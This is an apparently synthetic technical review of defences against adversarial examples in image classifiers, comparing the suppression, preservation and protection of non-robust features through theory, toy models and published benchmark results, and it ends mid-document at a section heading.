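# Protecting versus suppressing non-robust features in image classifiers, and the effect on adversarial generalisation

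## Robust features, non-robust features and the error a defence tries to reduce

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples how patterns in the pixels relate to the labels. Some of these patterns predict the label well on ordinary pictures, but a tiny, deliberate change to the pixels can make them indicate the wrong label. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features, and they are one reason classifiers with excellent test scores fail when somebody tampers with the input.

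People who design defences disagree about what to do with non-robust features. A defence can suppress them so that the classifier stops using them, preserve them on the grounds that they carry real information about the label, or protect them by training the classifier against attacks on those features. The term "protect" can mislead, because a classifier trained to protect a feature in this sense usually relies on it less. Comparing these options requires definitions of an attack and a feature, and a way to count errors.

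### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved each pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The original and the altered copy look the same to a human viewer. The network GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to a figure caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

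A small change to an image can fool a classifier if its direction is chosen to cause an error. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, points out that random noise has to be very large before it fools a typical network. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker changes each of $n$ pixel values by $\epsilon$, always in the direction that moves the score towards the wrong class. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. Doubling the number of pixels therefore doubles the change in the score, even though no pixel value changes by more than before. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error when the attacker could change pixel values,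 which run from 0 to 1, by 0.25.

The attack budget is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm caps the change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, or eight steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A claim that a model is robust means little without the budget and the norm, because training against one type of perturbation may not help against another.

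A budget can also be too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. From this small study they estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some attacks had changed the images so much that they no longer matched their original labels. Their scaling laws predict that networks will plateau at about the same accuracy, so zero error under attack is probably the wrong target on this benchmark.

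### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training does the same with images perturbed, within a budget, to make the current model's loss as large as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

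Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $S$ for the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains it.

In practice the two alternate. For each image in a batch, the algorithm starts from a random point within the budget and takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back within the budget whenever it leaves. This attack is called projected gradient descent. The algorithm then updates the parameters on the perturbed images as if they were the originals. Because this changes the model, it computes new perturbations for the next round. On CIFAR-10, with seven attack steps per image, Mądry and colleagues obtained a network that correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under a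 longer, 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training.

Training on random noise does not substitute for training on the inner attack. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a network had an error rate of 89.4% against their one-step attack. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%.

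For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. With labels of $+1$ or $-1$, the margin is the label times the classifier's score, and it is positive when the classifier is right. The worst perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ norm lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with this penalty subtracted from every margin, and the penalty grows with the weight that the model puts on the inputs the perturbation can change.

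### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The standard definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that its mean is zero and its variance is one. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

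It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the usefulness condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not meet the robustness condition for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Its worst-case average is negative, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label on average.

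In a toy problem with two inputs, the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The large input $x_L$ equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The small input $x_S$ equals one tenth of the label 95% of the time and one tenth of its opposite otherwise. Their errors are independent, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.2.

Scaled to variance one, the large feature is $f_L = x_L$ and the small feature is $f_S = 10\,x_S$. Their usefulness is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ respectively, so the small feature is the better predictor. The attack lowers $y f_L$ by 0.2, which leaves a worst-case average of 0.6, so the large feature is robust. The same attack lowers $y f_S$ by 2, because the scaling magnifies it tenfold. The small feature's worst-case average is therefore $0.9 - 2 = -1.1$, which makes it useful but non-robust.

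Whether a feature is robust in this sense depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can move each input by only 0.01, the small feature has a worst-case average of 0.8 and counts as robust.

Researchers often model the distinction between robust and non-robust features as a difference in scale. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses synthetic data in which robust features have high amplitude and non-robust features have low amplitude. It also makes the low-amplitude features more numerous, which the toy example leaves out. Nobody can list the features in real photographs, but *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) offers the intuition that a human face stays recognisable when its pixels are slightly distorted, whereas non-robust features look like noise to a person when isolated in an image.

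The definitions do not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that manipulate non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots peculiar to one trained network. The paper separates the two by testing whether an attack on one network also changes the output of other copies trained from different random starts. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a sizeable share of successful attacks with very small perturbation budgets were bugs, while most attacks with larger budgets manipulated non-robust features. A defence that dealt perfectly with every non-robust feature could therefore still leave some error.

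### Clean error and boundary error

The quantity a defence tries to reduce is the adversarial generalisation error, the error rate on new inputs under the worst allowed perturbation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts:

$$E_{\text{adv}} = E_{\text{clean}} + E_{\text{bnd}}$$

Clean error is the error rate on new, unperturbed inputs. Boundary error is the share of new inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to change the prediction. The two add up exactly to the error rate under attack, because any input misclassified under attack was either misclassified already or classified correctly until the attack changed the prediction.

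Boundary error can fall while clean error rises. In the toy problem, a classifier that uses only the small feature has a clean error of 5%, but the attacker can flip every correct answer, so its boundary error is 95% and its adversarial error is 100%. A classifier that uses only the large feature has a clean error of 10% and no boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues give a starker example. Inputs lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in strips as wide as the attack budget. A classifier that has learned the strips has no clean error, but its adversarial error is 100% because an attack can push any input across a boundary. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no boundary, so its clean and adversarial errors are both 50%. It has the lower adversarial error even though it ignores the input. Something similar happens in practice.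 Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack ended up predicting one fixed class, although the same networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training. Boundary error should therefore be judged together with clean error.

The same trade-off appears in milder form on real images. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on PathMNIST, a set of tissue-slide images, at a budget of 4/255, using accuracy averaged over the classes. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% and raised accuracy under attack from about zero to 57.45%. Clean error therefore rose from 11.5% to 23.9%, while boundary error fell from roughly 88.5% to 18.6%. Their sum fell from nearly 100% to 42.6%, so on this measure the trade-off was well worthwhile.

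The top model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on the public leaderboard RobustBench, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is 93.68% accurate on clean images and 73.71% accurate under attack, which gives a clean error of 6.3% and a boundary error of 20.0%. The best undefended model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 defended models with undefended ones, reaches 99.5% on clean images. Part of the gap comes from differences in network design. On average, the clean accuracy of the 98 models defended at 8/255 is 12.0 points below that of the best undefended model, but 7.6 points below that of undefended models with the same or a similar design.

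Measured boundary error is a lower bound, since a better attack may find flips that the test missed. Bunzel lists the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under the standard suite of attacks. RobustBench records a best known figure of 73.10% for the same model, from a different attack. This lower figure puts MeanSparse below the Bartoldson entry.

### Suppress, preserve and protect

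The three approaches differ in what they do to the training perturbation and what happens to the weight the model puts on a feature.

Suppressing a feature means removing it from the training images or the network's internal activations, or otherwise driving the model's reliance on it towards zero. Its weight ends at or near zero, and training need not perturb it. Preserving a feature means keeping the model reliant on it, for example by leaving it out of the training perturbation. The perturbation then penalises the weights on other features, and the preserved feature keeps its weight or gains some. Protecting a feature means aiming the training perturbation at it so that the model learns to withstand attacks on it. A linear model does this most easily by putting less weight on the feature, because the perturbation reduces the margin in proportion to that weight.

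The toy problem makes the difference concrete. Let the training perturbation move $x_L$ by up to $a_L$ and $x_S$ by up to $a_S$, and let the model's score be $w_L f_L + w_S f_S$. With the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, which is just the negative of the average margin, adversarial training maximises

$$w_L\,(0.8 - a_L) + w_S\,(0.9 - 10\,a_S)$$

for non-negative weights. The overall length of the weight vector has to be fixed, or the weights would grow without limit. Training then sets each weight in proportion to its bracket, and to zero where the bracket is negative. The table gives the outcome for several choices, with an attacker who can always move both inputs by 0.2 at test time.

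| Training | $a_L$ | $a_S$ | Share of weight on small feature | Clean error | Boundary error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 53% | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Preserve the small feature | 0.2 | 0 | 60% | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Protect it mildly | 0 | 0.05 | 33% | 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Protect it more | 0 | 0.08 | 11% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Suppress it (blank it out) | 0 | – | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

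With more than half the weight on the small feature, the classifier follows it whenever the two features disagree, and an attacker can flip every prediction. With mild protection, the classifier follows the large feature instead. The remaining boundary error comes from the 4.5% of inputs on which the large feature is right and the small one is wrong, where the margin is thin enough for an attack to cross. Stronger protection removes this error too. If training perturbs both inputs by the full 0.2, the bracketed term for the small feature becomes negative and its weight drops to zero, the same result as suppression.

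Protecting and preserving thus move the weight in opposite directions, to 33% or less in one case and up to 60% in the other, although the words are close to synonyms in everyday English. A defence described as one that "protects useful features" could be doing either, and readers can tell which by checking where the training perturbation is applied.

Protection and suppression can have the same result. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to stop the classifier learning useful but non-robust combinations of features. But in practice, suppression fixes the outcome in advance, while protection penalises reliance on the feature, so its final weight depends on the training data.

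Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, put the idea into a general form for linear classifiers with many inputs, using data whose features come in groups. Their defence matrix $\Sigma_\delta$ sets how far the training perturbation may move each feature, and the penalty on each training margin becomes

$$\varepsilon_t\,\frac{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\delta\,\theta}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

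where $\theta$ is now the vector of weights, $d$ the number of inputs and $\varepsilon_t$ the overall strength of the training perturbation. A large entry in the matrix makes weight on that feature expensive. Because they hold the overall size of the matrix fixed, more protection for one group of features means less for the others.

Protection and suppression do better in the toy example because the attacker's budget is large enough to reverse the small feature, which may not be true elsewhere. If the budget is cut to 0.01 and the trained classifiers stay the same, the preserving classifier does best, with an adversarial error of 5% compared with 10% for the protecting and suppressing classifiers.

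The toy model also assumes that the classifier is trained with the true averages, as if data were unlimited. A real classifier estimates its weights from a finite sample, and a penalty that steadies those estimates when examples are scarce might have a different effect when they are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues found that with abundant data, stronger protection of non-robust features raised clean error and lowered boundary error, and that their sum could rise or fall. Which gives the smaller adversarial generalisation error, protecting non-robust features or suppressing them, and does the answer change as the training data grow?

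## The case for suppressing non-robust features

The case for suppression rests on the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are sensitive to features that generalise well. If an attacker fools a classifier by changing a faint texture that no person would notice, the same change would not fool a classifier that made no use of the texture.

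Ilyas and colleagues claim that standard datasets contain useful non-robust features, and that models will stay vulnerable unless something discourages them from using these features. They do not claim that every attack exploits such features. Researchers have tried to discourage their use by filtering the training images and by damping activations inside the network. Others argue that adversarial training already suppresses non-robust features on its own.

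### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on images that lack them should produce a robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. They could not delete non-robust features directly, so they built a "robust" dataset that keeps only the features an adversarially trained network uses:

1. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with adversarial training and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.
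2. They took the activations in its second-to-last layer as the features it uses. The last layer is a linear classifier on these activations, so nothing else can affect the prediction.
3. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they picked a starting image at random from the training set, without regard to $y$.
4. They changed the pixels of the starting image by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, to bring its second-to-last-layer activations close to those of $x$.
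5. They gave the result the label $y$ and added it to the new dataset.

If $g$ is the function that turns an image into these activations, the new image is

$$x_r = \arg\min_{z}\;\lVert g(z) - g(x)\rVert_2$$

Starting from a random image should, on average, stop the other features from predicting the new label $y$. Any feature that the robust network ignores should keep its value from the starting image, whose class has nothing to do with $y$. This assumes that gradient descent on the pixels leaves the ignored features roughly unchanged, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check directly.

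They then trained a new network on this dataset in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images. They also tried starting from random noise instead of a random image. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Accuracy at $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
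|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Ordinary, control dataset started from images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained without any attacked images classified almost half of them correctly at the smaller budget, compared with 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. The control shows that the procedure alone does not produce this effect. The results were the same when the new network had a different design from the one used as the filter, so the dataset was not just passing on one network's weights. Stronger attacks did not remove the gain, and accuracy at a budget of 0.25 levelled off at 48.3% with up to 2,500 attack steps.

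This is good evidence that a large part of a network's vulnerability comes from the features in its training data, but weaker evidence for filtering as a defence. At a budget of 0.5, the network trained on the dataset started from images has a clean error of 14.6% and a boundary error of 63.6%, compared with 9.2% and 19.9% for the adversarially trained network. To find where some of the loss came from, Ilyas and colleagues tested one of their networks on filtered images. At a budget of 0.25, its accuracy was 77.3% on the filtered images it had trained on, 62.5% on new filtered images and 48.3% on the original test images. About half of the drop therefore came from poor generalisation and half from the mismatch between filtered and real photographs.

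Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and found a much larger gap. They also used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with adversarial training at 8/255 and a 100-step attack that pushes each image towards a chosen wrong class. Under attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate. The network trained on the robust dataset was only 2.0% accurate, although it classified 84.5% of clean images correctly.

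The change of norm explains part of the difference between the two studies. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74, over three times the largest budget in the original experiment. At 3/255, which allows an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.65, the network trained on the robust dataset was 42.2% accurate, against 3.7% for an ordinary network. The original finding therefore holds at small budgets but not at the usual budget of 8/255. On SVHN, a dataset of street-level photographs of house numbers, training on the robust dataset gave 12.7% accuracy at 8/255, against 63.2% for adversarial training.

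Earlier researchers had taken this gap as a sign that robust features alone cannot make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues found little support for another explanation, that the network had robust features but was vulnerable to adversarial bugs, which are blind spots peculiar to one trained network. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks showed signs of exploiting a bug, and most of the rest manipulated features that other copies of the network also used. When they repeated the filtering procedure with the new network as the filter, the resulting images looked more like those from an ordinary network than those from a robust one.

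They concluded that non-robust features had re-emerged. A dataset does not determine which features a network learns from it, because the network must also learn how to compute them, and it can combine many non-robust features into something that works like a robust one. If that is right, the experiment is evidence against filtering as a method but does not refute the reasoning behind suppression, because the network never stopped using non-robust features.

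### Damping channels inside the network

Other researchers have tried to suppress non-robust features in the network layers that compute them. Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of maps called channels. Each channel responds to a learned pattern, so it roughly corresponds to a feature.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared how clean and attacked images activate the 512 channels in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18. In a network trained without adversarial training, attacked images produced stronger activations overall and activated many channels that clean images of the same class rarely use. Adversarial training reduced the overall strength, but attacks still activated some of the rarely used channels. Bai and colleagues regard these channels as non-robust and redundant, and they designed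 channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) to reduce their activation.

CAS attaches a small linear classifier to a layer. The classifier averages each channel over the image and predicts the class from these averages, so its weights indicate how much each channel contributes to each class. During training, CAS multiplies every channel by its weight for the correct class. At test time, when the correct class is unknown, CAS uses the weights for the class that the small classifier predicts. The network and the small classifier train together on attacked images.

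In Bai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adding CAS to adversarial training raised accuracy from 46.5% to 48.9% against a 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.3% against the C&W attack, which targets the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other class score. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.3% to 86.8%. When the researchers kept the small classifier but left out the reweighting, accuracy under attack fell below that of plain adversarial training, so the gain depended on the reweighting.

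Some of the gains were suspiciously uneven. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from Zhang and colleagues, CAS added 3 points against PGD but 16 against C&W. A defence can produce this pattern by making one attack's search fail, without making the network much harder to fool.

The usual way to check is to adapt the attack to the defence. Adapted attacks had already exposed weaknesses in an older method, k-Winner-Takes-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, it was 50.7% accurate against PGD but only 16.7% accurate against an attack that averages over many steps. They also adapted their attacks on CAS to maximise the combined loss of the network and the module. CAS was 53.2% accurate against the averaging attack and 48.9% accurate against plain PGD. The averaging attack was therefore the weaker of the two against CAS, so it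 gives little information about the worst case.

*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a successor to CAS from the same year, replaced the small classifier's weights with gradients. A probe network makes a first prediction from a layer's activations, and the module calculates how strongly each channel affects the scores of the top few classes. It converts the results into non-negative importance scores and multiplies each channel by its score. Using several classes makes the importance scores less dependent on the top prediction, which an attack may have made wrong. Yan and colleagues reported a gain of 4 percentage points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against a 100-step PGD attack.

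The gains from CAS and CIFS disappeared under AutoAttack, a stronger test that consists of four fixed attacks. Three use the network's gradients and the fourth uses only its outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack on CAS, CIFS and their own module, A3, across three datasets, two network designs and three kinds of adversarial training. In all 18 combinations, CAS and CIFS did worse under AutoAttack than adversarial training without them. Gonçalves and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they used the original code and recommended settings, and the result was consistent.

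The table gives their figures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. For the last two rows, they trained the network with A3 and then changed the module at test time.

| Defence | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.0% | 49.1% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
| With CAS | 82.5% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 43.4% |
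| With CIFS | 80.6% | 51.3% | 49.1% | 43.7% |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 52.3% | 47.3% |
| With A3, module switched off | 85.1% | 51.6% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| With A3, selected channels set to zero | 85.0% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.6% |

A3 is a milder form of suppression. It averages each channel over the image, applies a learned linear map to the averages and produces a mask that selects some of the channels. It then compares $s_2$, the total activation in the selected channels, with $s_1$, the total activation in all channels:

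$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

The module multiplies the selected channels by $1-f$ and the others by $f$. If the total activation is 1,000 and the selected channels account for 100 of it, $f$ is about 0.67. The selected channels then keep about a third of their strength and the others keep about two thirds, so the network can still use both groups.

During training, the module also amplifies the same channels, by factors of $1+f$ and $2-f$. One added loss penalises the network when the attenuated activations lead to a worse prediction than the amplified ones. Another pulls together the network's outputs for clean and attacked images under attenuation, and pushes them away from the amplified output. At test time, A3 only attenuates the channels.

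A3 beat plain adversarial training under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations, by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points. In the ResNet-18 case in the table, clean error rises by 0.7 points and boundary error falls by 3.7, so adversarial error falls by 3.0 points.

It is less clear that suppression causes the improvement. With the module switched off at test time, the same network still scores 46.7% under AutoAttack, so the extra losses during training account for about 2.4 of the 3 points and attenuating the channels adds only 0.6. Against 20-step PGD, attenuation appears to add 7.1 points, but most of that must come from weakening that particular attack. Setting the selected channels to zero, which is suppression in the strict sense, does slightly worse than leaving them alone. When Gonçalves and colleagues increased the damping by putting the module after each of the last two blocks of the network,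 accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 36.9% and clean accuracy to 71.1%.

They also checked whether A3 only hides the gradients that attacks rely on. Accuracy fell as they increased the number of attack steps from 1 to 200 and as they enlarged the budget, and the attack that uses only outputs was weaker than those that use gradients. These results are what one would expect if the defence does not depend on hiding gradients. But they report no attack built around the module itself, such as one designed to make the mask select the wrong channels. The gain held under AutoAttack, but we don't yet know whether it would hold under an adapted attack.

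### Adversarial training as suppression

Supporters of suppression have a stronger argument in adversarial training, which has held up far better than the add-on modules. They argue that it works largely by reducing reliance on non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two classes of Gaussian data with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same variances. The most accurate classifier gives each input a weight of $\mu/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is that input's variance. An input that barely varies can therefore get a large weight even if its mean is tiny, and an attacker can easily push such an input past its mean. For small $\ell_2$ budgets, they showed that adversarial training leads to a classifier that treats the variance as if it were larger:

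$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here $1/\lambda$ grows with the attack budget. Suppose $1/\lambda$ is 0.1. The apparent variance of an input then rises from 1 to 1.19, which lowers its weight by 16%, while that of another input rises from 0.01 to 0.137, which lowers its weight by 93%. The penalty falls much more heavily on the low-variance input, which is easy to attack, but that input keeps some weight.

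Real networks show signs of the same shift. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest perturbation that would manipulate the features a CIFAR-10 network relies on. The average $\ell_2$ size was 0.38 for an ordinary network and 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. On SVHN the difference was smaller, with averages of 0.65 and 1.03 respectively.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) gives the fullest theoretical account. In its data model, an image consists of many patches, and each class has one robust and one non-robust feature. Some patches contain the robust feature at strength $\alpha$, and the others contain the non-robust feature at strength $\beta$, with random noise added to every patch. The robust feature is much stronger ($\alpha \gg \beta$), but the non-robust feature appears in many more patches. Li and Li's example is a picture of a cat,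 in which a few patches show an ear and most show faint texture. The attack budget is large enough to erase the non-robust feature from a patch but too small to erase the robust one.

The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network. Li and Li first show that such a network can reach almost zero loss on clean training data using either only robust features or only non-robust features, so the outcome depends on which features it learns first.

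They then prove a theorem about each kind of training. After ordinary training, the network has learned the non-robust features, so it classifies nearly all new clean images correctly but fails on nearly all attacked ones. The attack needs no access to the network because it only replaces the non-robust feature of the correct class with that of another class. After adversarial training, the network has learned the robust features, and its error on attacked images tends to zero as the patch dimension grows.

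The reason lies in how fast the network learns each feature. Let $A$ be the weight on the robust feature and $B$ the weight on the non-robust one. Early in ordinary training, with the activation function that Li and Li use, each step increases the weights roughly in proportion to

$$A^2 \sum_{\text{robust patches}} \alpha^3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2 \sum_{\text{non-robust patches}} \beta^3$$

In the simulation, each image has one robust patch with $\alpha = 2$ and 15 non-robust patches with $\beta = 1$. The sums are 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust feature, so the non-robust feature starts ahead. Its lead widens because a feature's weight grows faster as it gets larger. Once the network classifies the training images well, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to strengthen the robust feature.

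Adversarial training multiplies each term in the sums by a factor that shrinks as the network relies more on the feature, because the attack then targets that feature. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, the attack can remove at most 60% of the robust feature's strength in a patch, so the robust feature's factor never falls below $0.4^3 = 0.064$ and the network continues to learn it. The attack can remove the non-robust feature completely, so that feature's factor falls to zero and the network stops learning it.

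In the simulation, the network first learned mainly the non-robust feature and reached perfect accuracy on clean data but zero accuracy under attack. After about 150 rounds of training, the non-robust weight levelled off while the robust weight and accuracy under attack began to rise.

Li and Li's theorem on adversarial training covers the learning of robust features and the error under attack. They show the suppression of non-robust features only in a supporting analysis of a simplified case with no noise and unlimited data. In that case, the weight on the non-robust feature stops growing and the robust weight overtakes it, but the non-robust feature is not removed. The attack used in training takes a single gradient step, and Li and Li leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks to future work.

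They also tested the idea on real images, using the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues to make robust and non-robust versions of MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They then trained other networks on the original data and measured, during training, how well those networks classified each version. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the others. On all three datasets, networks mainly learned non-robust features under ordinary training. Adversarial training suppressed this and strengthened the learning of robust features.

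These results fit the theory, but the measurements have the same weakness as the filtering experiment. If robust datasets still contain non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues found, accuracy on such a dataset imperfectly measures how much a network has learned about robust features.

Adam Elimadi avoided this problem in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) by building the features by hand. The paper is about superposition, in which a network packs in more features than it has dimensions to hold separately. Its network compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and then outputs a reconstruction of the original 100. Elimadi made 30 features robust by multiplying them by 6.0 and the other 70 non-robust by multiplying them by 0.2. A feature counts as dropped if the network's weights for it are close to zero.

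With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. This happened at all four levels of sparsity that Elimadi tried, where sparsity is the share of features that are inactive in a typical input. At the two highest levels, a network with ordinary training dropped no features, so low amplitude alone does not explain why the adversarially trained network dropped the non-robust ones.

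The design largely guarantees this striking result. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the 70 weak features together carry only about 0.3% of the squared signal, so forgetting them adds almost nothing to the loss. The attacker may move the input by 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 1. That is about five times the largest value a weak feature can take, whereas an active strong feature has a value between about 4.7 and 6. The network also has no label to predict, so the features are not "useful" in the sense that matters for classification. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup only approximates robust and non-robust features in a classifier.

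A second, less contrived experiment in the same paper gave all 100 features the same amplitude. Adversarial training still made the network drop more features than ordinary training did, at every level of sparsity. This suggests that adversarial training tends to reduce the number of features a network represents, but the data had no non-robust group, so the result is not evidence that the network drops non-robust features in particular.

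### The cost in predictive information

The main objection to suppression is that it discards information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn to classify ordinary images from non-robust features alone. When they trained networks on their robust datasets, clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to about 85%, below the 90.8% that adversarial training achieved. Concern about the loss of label information led to Feature Separation and Recalibration, a later module that tries to recover useful signals from non-robust activations. Gonçalves and colleagues also cite this loss as a reason for attenuating channels instead of deleting them.

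Supporters of suppression can reply that accuracy on clean images is the wrong measure of a feature's value when an attacker is present, because a classifier that relies on a non-robust feature may then lose more than it gains. This reply is good if attacks are common and the perturbation budget is large enough to reverse the feature, but poor if most inputs are clean, or if the budget is small, as the toy problem showed.

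Advocates of suppression can also argue that the lost information may be redundant. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset with two inputs in which ordinary training uses both, although one is enough to classify every example correctly. Adversarial training forces the classifier to ignore the fragile input, and the classifier is then perfectly accurate with or without an attack. In Li and Li's data model, robust features alone are also enough for nearly perfect accuracy. A3 provides a small practical example: setting its selected channels to zero lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

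Real datasets may not contain this much redundancy. The A3 example comes from a network that had already lost accuracy through adversarial training, so it provides little evidence about the features that this training had discarded. In the Gaussian model, where each input carries information that the others lack, Ilyas and colleagues found that robust training prevents the classifier from reaching the best possible clean accuracy.

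They accept that robust training has another drawback. If it discards non-robust features, each example carries less usable information, so a network should need more examples to generalise well under attack. They connect this to a theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate but fragile classifier, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the input dimension.

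## The case for preserving non-robust features

Some researchers regard adversarial training's loss of predictive information as a flaw that a better defence could correct. They accept that non-robust features make a network vulnerable, but argue that discarding them loses more clean accuracy than necessary.

In *AGAIN* (2023), Yin, Yao and colleagues looked for information that adversarial training leaves unused. They used class activation mapping, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's decision. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 drew on a larger area than an adversarially trained one in 79% of images, although the average difference was small (54.9% of the map against 51.8%). They then took images that the adversarially trained network had classified correctly and erased the regions where the two networks differed. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 84.4%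 on clean images, but only from 76.9% to 72.3% on attacked ones. They concluded that these regions matter for clean images but have little effect on robustness, so a network could learn to use them without becoming much less robust.

The experiment has three weaknesses. If the adversarially trained network lost 15.6 points of clean accuracy, it was probably using the erased regions. Erasing part of an attacked image also removes part of the attack, which could hide some of the damage caused by losing information. The experiment also lacked a comparison with erasing random regions of the same size. A defence that kept the information and still withstood attacks would be better evidence, and researchers have tried several ways to build one.

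### Leaving meaningful regions unperturbed

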